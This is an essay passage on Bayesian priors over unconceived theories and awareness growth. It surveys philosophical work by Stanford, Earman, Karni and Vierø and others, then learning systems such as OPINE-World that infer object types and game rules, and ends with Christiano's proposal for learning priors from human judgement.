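How much the catch-all matters in practice depends on how often scientists overlook good theories. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in his book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that they do so regularly. Scientists often reach a fundamental theory by listing the plausible explanations and eliminating all but one, which works only if the true theory is on the list. In the ring, evidence against Flashes is strong evidence for Particle only if there is little chance that both are wrong.

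Stanford drew his evidence mainly from the history of biology. Darwin, for example, proposed that all parts of the body shed tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and carry the parent's features to the child. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same hereditary material. The evidence then available supported that idea about as well as Darwin's, and later biologists accepted something like it. Stanford found repeated cases of this kind and concluded that today's scientists are probably missing equally good alternatives to their theories.

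These alternatives need not make the same predictions as current theories forever. Stanford thinks that rivals built to be permanently indistinguishable, as Dreamer is from Particle, mostly bring back old philosophical puzzles. He is concerned with rivals that existing evidence does not yet distinguish from current theories. Later evidence may do so, but by then there will probably be other rivals that nobody has thought of.

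An older argument, the pessimistic induction, is that present theories will probably fail because many successful past ones did. Anjan Chakravartty called Stanford's version a red herring, but Magnus (2009) replied in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation* that it is the richer argument because it explains why science falls short. Stanford's argument also bears more directly on the catch-all, because it identifies what the scientist's list is likely to be missing, whereas the pessimistic induction suggests only that current theories are false.

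The main reply from scientific realists, who hold that our best theories are at least approximately true, is that we should believe only parts of a theory. Fresnel derived equations for the reflection of light from a theory of waves in an ether. Physicists later gave up the ether but kept the equations, so a realist who had believed only the equations would not have had to give up any beliefs. On this view, the catch-all could be very probable without current science being badly mistaken, because many of the theories in it would share the parts of current theories that realists believe. This reply is less helpful for setting a prior over ontologies, because in this case physicists gave up the part of the theory that described what light is made of.

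Other critics dispute the induction itself. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) denies that history gives evidence of plausible unconceived alternatives in any particular field. It argues that realists must instead find evidence that such alternatives are unlikely, and may be able to in the long run. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* finds no simple definition of a "relevant" missed theory that makes the argument as strong as it first appears. If any overlooked variant counts, scientists miss theories constantly but harmlessly, whereas there are fewer historical examples if the missed theory must be radically different and equally well supported.

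Scientists may also be able to rule out many alternatives before anybody has described them, because a serious alternative has to fit well-tested theories in neighbouring fields. Tulodziecki (2025), in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, argues that theoretical virtues such as simplicity can help to resolve actual cases in which the evidence does not decide between theories. But scientists can compare theories on these virtues only after somebody has stated them.

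### How a new theory gets its probability

Suppose somebody now proposes a new theory of the ring, called Lamp. A lamp at the centre turns clockwise and lights one cell after another, so the first bright cell determines the rest of the sequence. The agent gives Lamp a prior of 0.04. If it kept a reserve, it can take the 0.04 from the catch-all and leave the other theories' probabilities unchanged. If it had divided all its probability between Flashes and Particle in the same two-to-one ratio, it has to multiply both by 0.96 to make room.

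| | Flashes | Particle | Lamp | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a reserve, before | 0.6 | 0.3 | not yet proposed | 0.1 |
| With a reserve, after | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Without a reserve, before | 0.667 | 0.333 | not yet proposed | none |
| Without a reserve, after | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 | none |

Flashes remains twice as probable as Particle with or without a reserve. But the agent without a reserve gave Lamp no probability until somebody mentioned it, and it still gives none to theories that nobody has proposed.

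These are priors, so an agent that has already seen the three clockwise moves must also update on them for Lamp, under which they had probability 1. With the reserve, Lamp is then slightly ahead of Particle, by 0.04 to 0.0375 (0.3/8), while without it the two are equal. The result here depends little on the choice of method but heavily on the choice of 0.04. If the agent had given Lamp 0.004 from the reserve, Particle would still be about nine times as probable, and Lamp would need four more clockwise moves to overtake it.

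Neither method gives a basis for choosing the 0.04. In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), the philosopher John Earman called the considerations that determine such priors "arational". He described scientists as drawing on the catch-all's probability when they "shave off" a new theory, and he was dissatisfied with the catch-all for two reasons.

One problem was that the reserve shrinks with each new theory. Lamp took 40% of it. If each later theory also takes 40% of what is left, the eleventh theory starts with a probability of about 0.00024, even if it is as good as Lamp. Evidence that is very improbable under every listed theory can refill the reserve, but the agent would again need the unknown x to calculate by how much.

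Earman also thought that shaving off was a poor description of scientific revolutions. Sometimes a new theory describes a possibility that scientists could have expressed but had overlooked. Lamp is an example, since anybody who understands the ring can understand a lamp. More radical theories change the space of possibilities, and it's doubtful that a scientist had already set aside probability for something she couldn't have understood.

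### Reverse Bayesianism

Philosophers and economists use "awareness growth" for an agent's coming to consider a hypothesis that was not in its hypothesis space before. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a general rule for it. If A and B are incompatible possibilities that the agent already considered, P is its old probability function and P⁺ its new one, then

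P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Reverse Bayesianism is named by comparison with Bayes' rule. When evidence eliminates some possibilities, Bayes' rule scales up the probabilities of the rest by a common factor. Under reverse Bayesianism, the probabilities of the old possibilities shrink by a common factor to make room for new ones. Both ring updates followed this rule.

Karni and Vierø derived the rule from conditions on how people choose. Roughly, if a person's preferences between bets on Flashes and bets on Particle stay the same after she hears of Lamp, then her relative probabilities for the two must also stay the same. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised the result to discoveries that also rule out something the person had thought possible.

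Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, accept the rule for rival scientific theories in simple cases but deny that rationality requires it in general. In one of their examples, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late. You conclude that they are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. It seems reasonable to become less confident of an affair relative to ordinary friendship, but the rule would keep the ratio of those two probabilities fixed.

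The party example is an expansion because it adds a new possibility alongside the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson also give an example of refinement, which divides existing possibilities more finely. You are wondering whether tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy, and then realise that its language may be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, which you associate with thrillers. A thriller now seems more likely than before, although you have added no new kind of film.

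A defender of the rule could divide these episodes into two steps. The person first becomes aware of the new possibility and keeps the old ratios, then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson object that the person makes no new observation between the steps that would justify changing the ratios, so the extra step only protects the rule.

In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2021) makes the problem more precise with two examples. You are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who lives there too, and you hear somebody singing in the shower. You give probability 0.5 to the landlord and 0.5 to Bob. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so "a tenant is singing" also has probability 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant.

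The rule requires the landlord to remain as probable as Bob and as probable as "a tenant". Bob and "a tenant" must then have the same probability, so you have to be certain that the other tenant isn't the singer, even once you've thought of him. The sensible response is to keep only the landlord and Bob equal. You might give each of them 0.4 and the other tenant 0.2, which raises the probability of "a tenant" to 0.6.

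In the companion example, somebody is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You assign probability 0.5 each to heads, tails and "the lion will land face up". You then realise that some coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. Reassigning probability as in the singer example would give heads 0.4, the lion 0.4 and Stonehenge 0.2, which implies that a fair coin lands tails 60% of the time. Instead, heads should stay at 0.5, and Stonehenge's probability should come only from the lion's.

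The old probabilities have the same structure in both examples, so no rule based only on them can give the right answer in both. Mahtani's explanation is that people have attitudes even towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. Somebody who has visited Bob's small flat for years would be astonished to learn of another tenant, but a first-time visitor would not. On Mahtani's view, these attitudes help determine where the probability for a new possibility should come from.

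When a philosopher proposes a new form of idealism, an agent has to decide which theories should lose probability to it. If general arguments about mind and matter determine how probable it is that the world is mental, the new form should take its probability from the older forms, leaving the total for idealism unchanged. But if the new form avoids an objection that had defeated the older ones, idealism as a whole should become more probable. An agent that assigns probability to the new form by scaling down all its existing theories in proportion would miss this difference.

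Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, takes Mahtani's examples to show that a theory of awareness growth needs two parts. An agent must first work out how its set of possibilities has changed, and then extend its probabilities to the new set. In the flat example, the agent would have to notice that "Bob" and "a tenant" no longer pick out the same possibility before deciding which ratios to keep. This order is reasonable, but the agent still needs to know something about flats and coins to do both steps well. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, says that epistemologists have many arguments for their account of learning from evidence but no satisfactory account of awareness growth.

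### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn keep the catch-all but follow Shimony in not giving it a definite number. They call their approach open-minded Bayesianism and develop two versions of it.

In the vocal version, the catch-all's prior is an unspecified number τ between 0 and 1, and its likelihood is an unspecified x. The prior of each listed theory is its probability among the listed theories, multiplied by 1 − τ. The symbols remain in every calculation, so the agent can work out the ratios between the listed theories' probabilities but not the probabilities themselves. In the silent version, the agent leaves out the symbols and makes all its probabilities conditional on one of the listed theories being true.

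Their main example is a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each one for *Salmonella*. She assumes that a dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the proper precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. All five tests are positive. The probability of this result is 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one. If the two were equally probable at the start, the careless kitchen is now more than three million times as probable, and it looks almost certain if no other explanation is considered.

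But five positive tests would be surprising even in a careless kitchen, so the inspector wonders whether her test strips are contaminated. Contaminated strips would give a positive result for any food. She gives the new hypothesis the prior it would have had if she had thought of it at the start. If all three priors are equal, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. She doesn't need to test another dish, because the old results support the new theory even though she formed it after seeing them.

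Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend using both versions. The inspector can use the silent version while her list of hypotheses seems adequate, then switch to the vocal version when she adds a hypothesis and has to give it a prior. If she used only the silent version, she could choose almost any posterior for the contaminated strips without showing how the old tests affected it.

They accept that the resulting beliefs are conditional. In the ring, the agent may conclude that Particle is 32 times as probable as Flashes, but not that Particle is more likely true than false. The ratio is enough to choose between the two theories, but not to decide how much to stake on Particle or whether to spend money looking for a better theory.

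Leaving τ unspecified also answers Earman's complaint that the reserve runs out, since nobody can exhaust a quantity of unknown size. Wenmackers and Romeijn even allow τ to be extremely close to 1, which would describe a sceptic who thinks all existing theories are almost certainly false but still responds to evidence about which of them is better. They admit that the complaint applies again once someone gives τ a definite value.

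Wenmackers and Romeijn's framework is also limited in how it handles rival ontologies, because they define a hypothesis by the probabilities it gives to possible observations and leave out the theory behind it. Dreamer gives the same probabilities as Particle, so the agent couldn't separate it from the catch-all as a new hypothesis. The framework also starts with a fixed set of possible observations, and they leave open how to deal with a theory that changes this set.

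*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that a Bayesian who learns from old evidence also loses the classical guarantee that their predictions will eventually merge with those of the true hypothesis if that hypothesis is on the list. The guarantee can fail when people keep proposing theories that fit the past too closely. After every hundred ticks of the ring, for example, somebody could propose that exactly those hundred ticks were inevitable. Each such theory gives the past a probability of 1, so it can become more probable than the true theory until its next prediction fails and somebody replaces it.

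The paper's solution is to neutralise the old evidence. When the agent adds a theory, it treats the past data as having been as probable under that theory as the agent thought at the time. The new theory then gains no probability from fitting the past, only from predicting new data well. This stops the overfitted theories, but it would also stop the inspector from concluding that her strips were contaminated until she had run more tests. The universal prior avoids this trade-off by penalising a theory for the length of any data its program contains.

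Steele and Stefánsson raise a more basic objection to using a catch-all. "None of the theories I have considered" seems to make sense only relative to some set of all possible theories, and a person who can't describe the missing theories has no obvious access to that set. They allow that somebody may entertain a vague hypothesis of this form, but see no proof that rationality requires it. De Canson defends catch-alls and the ordinary Bayesian framework in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*. She holds that awareness growth is always a refinement, in which people learn to distinguish possibilities they had previously lumped together. In the ring, an agent that learns about Lamp would divide "something else" into "a turning lamp" and "something else again".

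### The size of the reserve

An agent that has to act may need to reserve a definite probability for unknown theories, even if philosophers advise against it. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine. Such people assign a probability to discovering an unknown consequence and a value to that consequence, and both affect their choices. Somebody who expects unpleasant surprises might pay extra for a familiar option. The model can represent her reserve, but it doesn't determine whether its size is sensible.

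Statisticians can sometimes estimate the probability of the unknown from data. I. J. Good published a method in 1953 that he credited to Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies, and five of the species among them have turned up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species is

n₁ / n = 5 / 100 = 5%

where n is the number of butterflies and n₁ is the number of species seen once. To see why, imagine setting aside one of the 100 butterflies at random and treating it as the next catch. It belongs to a species missing from the other 99 only if it is one of the five single specimens, and the chance of that is 5%. The naturalist needs no list of undiscovered species and no idea of how many there are.

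The naturalist does need to assume that the next butterfly comes from the same population as the others, that the order of the catches doesn't matter, and that she can tell species apart. Steele and Stefánsson mention a related approach by the statistician Sandy Zabell, which uses hypotheses abstract enough to cover whatever kinds turn up. The naturalist knows in advance that anything new she finds will be another species to add to a list.

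These assumptions fit scientific theories badly. Scientists look for ideas that solve the problems of earlier theories, so they aren't drawing at random from a fixed population. The order of proposals matters, and each one changes what comes next. The estimate also depends on how someone groups the theories. Suppose ten biologists have each proposed a slightly different theory of heredity. If a historian counts ten theories that have each appeared once, the estimated chance that the next proposal will be new is 100%. If she groups them into two families of five, the estimate is 0%, because no family has appeared only once.

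Even with an agreed grouping, the method would estimate the probability that the next proposal will be of a new kind, not the probability that the true theory is of a kind nobody has proposed, which is what the catch-all represents. Unlike a naturalist, who can identify a butterfly's species once it is caught, a scientist cannot tell from any single observation which theory is true.

Stanford's history suggests instead counting how often scientists who believed they had considered every serious option turned out to be wrong. Economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin similarly let an agent base its reserve on its own past experience of overlooking things. Suppose a historian finds ten lists of theories that scientists thought were complete, and eight of them lacked the theory that their successors accepted. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure,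 gives a probability of 9/12, or 75%, that the next such list will be incomplete.

But revolutions are easier to remember than theories that nobody replaced. If the historian adds thirty fields in which the old theory survived, the estimate falls to 9/42, or about 21%. Her estimate could also be too low, because her records include an overlooked theory only if somebody eventually thought of it. And if *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* is right, neither figure applies to a particular field without evidence about that field.

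Because the range is so wide, an agent might do better to check whether the exact figure affects its decision. If a person has no idea what the missing theories predict, she can make the same choice between Flashes and Particle as a guide to the next bright cell whether she reserves 21% or 75% for them. The figure may affect her choice if she is deciding whether to pay for another year of looking for new theories, and she then has to judge how thoroughly people have already searched in that field.

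## Systems that infer what kinds of things exist

An agent that reserves probability for unknown theories must still come up with those theories before it can test them. Researchers have built learning systems that do part of this in limited domains. A system that starts with several ways of dividing up its data and infers which one fits has a prior over ontologies in a modest sense.

### A prior over structural forms

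Linnaeus found that species form a tree of groups within groups, and Mendeleev found that the properties of the elements recur periodically. Kemp and Tenenbaum (2008), in *The discovery of structural form*, treated both as discoveries of a new form of structure. Standard algorithms could not make such discoveries because a programmer had to choose the form first. For example, a clustering algorithm that builds trees will build a tree from any data.

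Kemp and Tenenbaum's method separates a form F, such as "tree" or "ring", from a structure S, which is a particular graph of that form with every item in its place. For data D,

P(S, F | D) ∝ P(D | S) · P(S | F) · P(F)

where ∝ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. P(F) is the prior over forms, P(S | F) spreads each form's probability over its structures, and P(D | S) measures how well a structure explains the data. The learner looks for the form and structure with the highest posterior.

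Suppose an agent in the ring world doesn't know which cells are neighbours. It gives a probability of 1/2 each to a ring and a chain, and treats all arrangements of the eight cells within a form as equally likely. There are 2,520 possible rings and 20,160 possible chains, so any particular ring starts out eight times as probable as any particular chain. The agent then sees the brightness move between every pair of consecutively numbered cells, but never between eight and one. Only one ring and one chain fit these moves. A particle at either end of the chain has to turn back, so each departure from cell one or cell eight has probability 1 on the chain and 1/2 on the ring. After three such departures the ring and the chain are equally probable, and a fourth makes the chain twice as probable. If the brightness moved from cell eight to cell one, the chain's probability would fall to zero.

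The method chose different forms for different datasets: a tree for similarities between animal species, a chain for the votes of Supreme Court justices, a partition into separate cliques for friendships among prisoners, and an order for power relations in a troop of monkeys.

Tenenbaum later criticised this approach with Lake and Lawrence. In *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation* (2016), they objected that the learner considers only the forms its designers supply. If the eight cells lay on two loops that shared a cell, the agent in the example would give the true layout no probability. Lake and colleagues replaced the list of forms with a much broader space of graphs and a preference for graphs with few connections. This resembles Kokotajlo's suggestion, because the designer supplies a general preference and doesn't have to think of specific forms such as rings.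 The designer still decides that the answer will be a graph and which items it has to connect.

### Unknown numbers of objects

Kemp and Tenenbaum's learner was given the animals or judges it had to arrange, but an air traffic system may have to infer how many aircraft are producing the signals on its radar. Milch and Russell survey languages that combine logic with probability and argue that these languages should represent uncertainty about which objects exist, as well as about the properties and relations of known objects. Models that do this are called open-universe models.

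*BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced a language called BLOG, short for Bayesian logic, for writing probability models of worlds that may contain different numbers of objects, with no upper limit. A model defines a single probability distribution over these worlds as long as its dependencies don't run in a circle. Complete inference algorithms exist for a large part of the language.

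In *BLOG*, Ferris presents the language with a standard example, an urn containing an unknown number of balls. Each ball is equally likely to be blue or green. Somebody repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back, but gets the colour wrong 20% of the time. The agent has to infer how many balls there are and whether the same ball came up twice.

Suppose the urn holds either one ball or two, with equal probability, and that five of ten draws look blue and five look green. If there is only one ball, the observer must have misread its colour five times, and the probability of the exact sequence is 0.8⁵ × 0.2⁵, or about 0.0001. If there are two, they have different colours half the time, and each draw is then equally likely to look blue or green. Averaged over the same-colour and different-colour cases, the probability of the sequence is about 0.0005. The agent's probability that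 there are two balls therefore rises from 50% to 84%, although it has never seen two balls side by side.

Working out whether two draws picked the same ball requires a similar calculation. If the urn holds two balls, any two draws have an even chance of picking the same one. If one draw looked blue and the other green, that chance drops to about 39%. The same ball is still possible because the observer may have misread one of the colours.

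The agent can infer that there are objects it has never distinguished, and might conclude that there are a thousand of them, but the programmer has already declared that they are balls. It could not conclude that a coloured lamp under the urn makes the same balls look different at different times unless the programmer had included lamps.

### Theories written as game rules

A learner can also infer what type of thing each object is and how the types affect one another. *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) describes such a learner for simple video games, in which a player sees a grid of coloured squares and must discover the rules. Each theory T is a program in the Video Game Description Language. It gives every colour a type, such as "missile", and specifies what happens when two colours collide, what earns rewards, and how the player wins or loses.

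The prior treats all object types as equally likely. It assigns a 25% chance that any two kinds of object interact, and a 10% chance that the destruction of a given kind counts towards a win or a loss. Adding an interaction cuts a theory's prior to a third or less, because an interaction is a third as likely as no interaction and the prior divides that 25% among the possible kinds of interaction. Theories with fewer rules therefore tend to start with higher probabilities.

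With five objects there are already more than 10²⁰ theories, so the learner keeps only 20 at a time. It replaces those that explain the evidence badly with copies of better ones, then tries changing single rules. To test a theory, it runs the program from an earlier state of the game, repeats the action it took, and counts how often the observed event occurs in 20 simulations. It also seeks out collisions for which its 20 theories make different predictions.

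The learner can take advice from earlier players. If E is its own experience and L is the advice, then

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) · P(L | T) · P(T)

P(L | T) is the probability that someone who believed T would have given this advice. Colas and colleagues estimate it with a language model, a system trained on text to predict how a text continues. They give the model a description of T and calculate the probability it assigns to the exact message. A player who thinks yellow objects are deadly is more likely to write "Avoid yellow at all cost", so this message raises the probability of theories in which yellow objects are deadly.

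In the calculation for idealism, the agent had to judge which formalisation captured a sentence's meaning. Here, it has to judge which theory would lead someone to say the sentence, which is easier when the speaker has played the same game and the theories are already written down. Colas and colleagues tested people and simulated learners on ten games and found that advice reduced risky collisions and sped up important discoveries in both groups. But every theory is a program in the same game language, so if advice concerned something the language can't express, the learner would have no suitable theory whose probability it could raise.

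### How OPINE-World finds a missing distinction

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. An agent sees a picture and knows which actions it may take, but has to work out what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels may introduce new objects and rules. In *OPINE-World*, Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) built a system for these games around Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic.

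In OPINE-World, Claude writes a Python program that turns each picture into a list of objects with types and properties. The program also predicts what each action will do and searches for a sequence of actions that earns a reward. When a prediction fails, the system abandons its plan and collects a few related failures. Claude then revises the program until it again reproduces the recorded history.

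Alongside the program, the system keeps notes in ordinary language. These can include ideas too vague to run, such as a suspicion that some colour affects how an object behaves, as well as unanswered questions and explanations that Claude has rejected. In one game, for example, pressing a plate moved a gate, and Claude at first thought the gate would stay in its new position permanently. On a later level, a second press moved it back. Claude revised its note to give the new rule and explain that the earlier levels fit both rules, because nothing had pressed the plate twice under the right conditions.

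The system also counts what happens to each type of object after each action in each kind of surroundings. It estimates the probability q of an effect e within such a group as

q(e) = (1 + number of times e occurred) / (m + n)

where n is the number of observations in the group and m is the number of different effects the system has recognised in any group, or 2 if it has recognised fewer. The added 1 comes from a symmetric Dirichlet prior, which treats every effect as though the agent had already seen it once. The system then calculates how mixed the effects are, using their normalised entropy:

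η = −[sum of q(e) · log q(e) over all effects e] / log m

This is 1 when all effects are equally probable and approaches 0 when one effect is nearly certain.

Courtis and colleagues give the example of a player who tries to move right ten times, succeeds six times and stays put four times. If these are the only two effects, their estimated probabilities are 7/12 and 5/12, and the entropy η is about 0.98. Suppose the system then splits the attempts by whether there was a wall on the right. All six successes had open space and all four failures had a wall. The average entropy of the two groups, weighted by size, is about 0.59.

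The system accepts a distinction like this one if the average falls by at least 0.05 and at least one new group has three or more observations, at least 95% of which show the same effect. A fixed procedure generates some candidate distinctions from neighbouring objects and other visible properties. Claude can also define new properties as Python functions, which must pass a similar test.

High entropy doesn't prove that a distinction is missing. A group with one observation and two possible effects has an entropy of 0.92 because the agent has seen so little. The system therefore multiplies entropy by the number of observations when it decides which groups Claude should examine. Even a large mixed group may result from a mistake in tracking objects, or from something hidden in the game's past. For this reason, Courtis and colleagues now call the average entropy "aggregate uncertainty" instead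 of "ontology error", the term they used in earlier records.

This method relies on the games being deterministic. An agent that described the ring by eight fixed frequencies could not tell that its description was missing something, because it could attribute every unexpected result to chance. OPINE-World doesn't allow for chance, so it treats persistently mixed results as a reason to revise its description.

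The same assumption would fail in the ring world, where the particle steps left or right at random. With plenty of data, grouping the observations by the current bright cell would reduce the entropy of the next cell's position from 1 to 1/3. But within each group, each of the two neighbouring cells would light up about half the time, far below the 95% the test requires. The system would reject the correct distinction and keep looking for something that determines the direction. Courtis and colleagues acknowledge that worlds with real randomness would need a different method.

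### Results with and without each part

The benchmark scores each completed level by dividing a human reference number of actions by the agent's number and squaring the result, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the reference gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count more, and unfinished levels earn nothing.

On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Opus 4.8 alone scored 1.5%, while OPINE-World with the same model scored 78.40% and completed 20 games. When Courtis and colleagues removed the Bayesian layer that counts effects, the score fell to 58.16% and the system completed 12 games. The remaining gain of about 57 points over Claude alone depends on the other parts of the system, such as the program, the planner and the checks against past observations.

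Courtis and colleagues compared the records of the two versions to see where the layer helped. Without the layer, the agent often kept rearranging familiar objects after this had stopped working. In one game, it tried many ways of docking the same pieces together because it had not understood the interaction it needed. In seven games, they found no meaningful difference in what the two versions tested, and in another, the full system spent effort on an uncertainty irrelevant to the goal.

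Replacing the layer with random exploration lowered the score more than removing the layer alone. With a limit of 400 actions per game, the full system scored 65.97% and the version without the layer scored 52.96%. A third version, which had no layer but a 10% chance of exploring a random object each time it made a plan, scored 39.49%.

The evidence for the verbal notes comes from a much smaller experiment, in which Courtis and colleagues ran Claude on a low-effort setting in a single game, g50t, five times with the notes and five times without. In the runs without notes, they removed prose and comments from the stored model, so Claude could not read its earlier explanations when it started a new session. It could still reason in words during a session and still had the observations and the feedback on its program. The experiment therefore tests whether keeping explanations helps, and has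 little bearing on whether an agent needs words to think of new hypotheses.

The system took an average of 217 actions to complete the first three levels with the notes and 438 without them. A permutation test gave p = 0.024, without adjustment for the other outcomes tested. Much of the gap comes from two runs without notes that took 626 and 756 actions. The other three runs without notes took between 249 and 289. The medians are closer, at 227 with notes and 289 without.

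Courtis and colleagues also gave Claude the same record of 757 actions with and without notes, so that differences in exploration could not affect the result. On 100,000 moves that Claude had not seen, its programs made exactly correct predictions 83.9% of the time with notes and 66.9% without. Results varied widely across the five runs in each condition, and every run used the game g50t, so it is unclear how much the notes help in the other 24 games.

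Another version of this experiment shows a risk of committing to an ontology too early. When Courtis and colleagues required Claude to organise its rules by object type, accuracy fell to 64.4%, the lowest of any condition. Many effects in g50t involve several objects at once and are hard to assign to any one of them. The successful programs recorded the state of each object separately but computed their interactions together.

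Introducing new kinds of objects also removed much of OPINE-World's advantage in repairing its programs. After Courtis and colleagues changed the direction the game's sliding doors moved, the full system altered about five lines of code on average, compared with 314 for programs that put all their rules in one large function. When later levels introduced new objects and relations, the averages were 108 and 116 lines, respectively.

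### An ontology that constrains probabilities

OPINE-World can add terms to its vocabulary during a game. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (Soru, 2026) proposes an agent that starts with a shared vocabulary and derives part of its prior from that vocabulary. The paper presents a vision for future systems and reports no experiments.

Soru starts from knowledge graphs, which store facts as three-part statements such as "Andrea likes Ferrari". An ontology here is a vocabulary for these statements, plus axioms such as "every courier is a visitor". The agent has a probability distribution over possible graphs and updates it by Bayes' rule.

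The axioms restrict this distribution. If statement A implies statement B, then P(A) can't exceed P(B). Suppose a camera's software gives a probability of 0.9 that an object is a cup but only 0.6 that it is a container. Every cup is a container, so at least one number is wrong. Soru suggests a layer that replaces such numbers with consistent ones. If it makes the smallest total squared change, both probabilities become 0.75. A class the agent has never seen can inherit some probability from the broader class that contains it.

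An ontology's axioms leave most of the prior undecided, although Soru writes that "the ontology is the prior". In one example, a camera records a person carrying a box to the gate at 22:04, and the agent has to judge whether this is a delivery or a burglary. The axioms imply that "courier" can't be more probable than "visitor", so its probability could be anything from zero up to that of "visitor". The useful numbers come from other sources, including burglary rates and the carrier's usual delivery hours.

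Some axioms are too strong. Soru makes "courier" and "burglar" mutually exclusive so that the two explanations compete for probability. An agent with this axiom gives zero probability to a courier who is also a burglar, even after seeing a clear recording of one.

Observations can change which statements the agent believes, but the vocabulary and axioms are part of the model's definition. A designer who wanted the agent to question them could borrow Kemp and Tenenbaum's extra level. If Σ is an ontology and G is a graph of statements written in it, the posterior would be

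P(G, Σ | D) ∝ P(D | G) · P(G | Σ) · P(Σ)

Soru's model has no P(Σ), so it has a prior within an ontology but none over ontologies. Adding one would require even more computation, and Soru already lists the amount required among the proposal's unsolved problems. Another unsolved problem is deciding when two names refer to the same thing. BLOG was designed to represent this kind of uncertainty.

### What the designers had already decided

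| Work | What the designers fix | What the agent infers |
|---|---|---|
| Kemp and Tenenbaum | A list of forms and the items to arrange | The best form and arrangement |
| Milch and colleagues | The kinds of object and their possible properties | How many objects exist and which observations concern the same one |
| Colas and colleagues | A language of object types, collisions and goals | The type of each colour and the rules of the game |
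| Courtis and colleagues | A deterministic world of objects, described in Python | Types, properties, rules and goals |
| Soru (proposal only) | A vocabulary and its axioms | Which statements in the vocabulary are true |

None of these systems chooses among fundamental ontologies. By Kokotajlo's criterion, a hypothesis about fundamental ontology must include the claim that it describes the lowest level of the world. A tree of species does not include that claim, since animals can form a tree whether they consist of particles or ideas. In g50t, a program that mentions gates predicts equally well whether gates are basic or consist of smaller parts in the game's code. OPINE-World checks only whether the program reproduces what happened, so it could not settle this question, just as an agent in the ring could not decide between Particle and Dreamer.

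Still, OPINE-World somewhat supports Kokotajlo's optimism, if by open-mindedness he meant a tendency to invent new ontologies and try them out. The system detects where its description fails, prompts Claude for a new distinction, and keeps it if it passes a test. Nobody had to list gates and plates beforehand. In small deterministic games, this was enough to complete most of the benchmark.

However, OPINE-World has no general rule for assigning probabilities to ontologies. Its Dirichlet prior covers the effects within a group. The system assigns no probability to a note such as "a second press moves the gate back", although other systems do calculate posteriors for hypotheses stated in words. It also does not compare the probabilities of two programs that both fit the record.

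Bensinger's concern about vetting applies more to OPINE-World than to the older systems. A person can read Kemp and Tenenbaum's whole list of forms before running the learner. With OPINE-World, a person can inspect each distinction after Claude proposes it, but has no list of the distinctions Claude would never propose. Courtis and colleagues chose the thresholds for accepting new distinctions, but Claude's training largely determined which ones it would propose.

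## Language models as the source of the prior

OPINE-World uses a language model to propose new distinctions, but not to judge how probable they are. An agent could use a language model for both. People can usually say how plausible they find a sentence, even if nobody has formalised it, and language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing. If an agent used a model's plausibility judgements as its prior, it could weigh hypotheses stated in ordinary words, and its designers would not have to formalise monads or morality fluid beforehand.

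### Learning the prior from people

In alignment research, the idea began with a worry about neural networks. In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (2020) describes a set D of questions with known answers, such as forecasts from the last few years, and a set D* of questions about the years to come. The usual method is to fit a network to D and run it on D*. Many networks would fit D, and the one that training finds depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to produce some generalisations rather than others that also fit the data. This might be a bias towards small weights, for example, or towards whatever the training algorithm reaches most easily. Christiano calls this a strange prior, far from what an ideal person would believe after learning from D.

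He tries to replace it with human judgement. If both sets are small, a person can study D and forecast D* without machine learning. If only D* is large, people can answer a random sample of its questions, and a network can learn to predict their answers to the rest. The difficult case is when D has billions of examples, too many for anyone to read.

For this case, Christiano introduces Z, a few pages of background material containing models, assumptions and estimates. People say how probable Z is, and how probable each answer y to a question x would be if everything in Z were true. A network f learns to imitate their answers to the second question. A search then looks for the text that maximises

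log Prior(Z) + sum of log f(y | x, Z) over all pairs (x, y) in D

This is the log prior plus the log likelihood, so the search is for the text with the highest posterior. People then use that text to answer questions from D*. They never have to think about more than one example at a time.

In the ring world, suppose a person gives a probability of 0.1 to "each cell lights up at random" and 0.01 to "a particle moves to a neighbouring cell at each tick". They then give each cell a probability of 1/8 if the random account is true, and each neighbouring cell a probability of 1/2 if the particle account is true. After two moves between neighbours, the particle account has the higher score, without anyone having written a program.

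In the comments under his post, Christiano compares the person, with any help they have, to the programming language of the universal prior, and Z to the program. Human judgement replaces the reference machine, much as Pruss recommended. Idealism would start with whatever probability people give it, roughly as Kokotajlo wanted.

However, the method needs people to judge likelihoods as well as priors. Most people would give the next bright cell the same probability whether or not they assumed the world is made of mind, so the data would not change their prior odds on idealism. The method can weigh informal hypotheses against evidence only when people have some idea of what those hypotheses imply.

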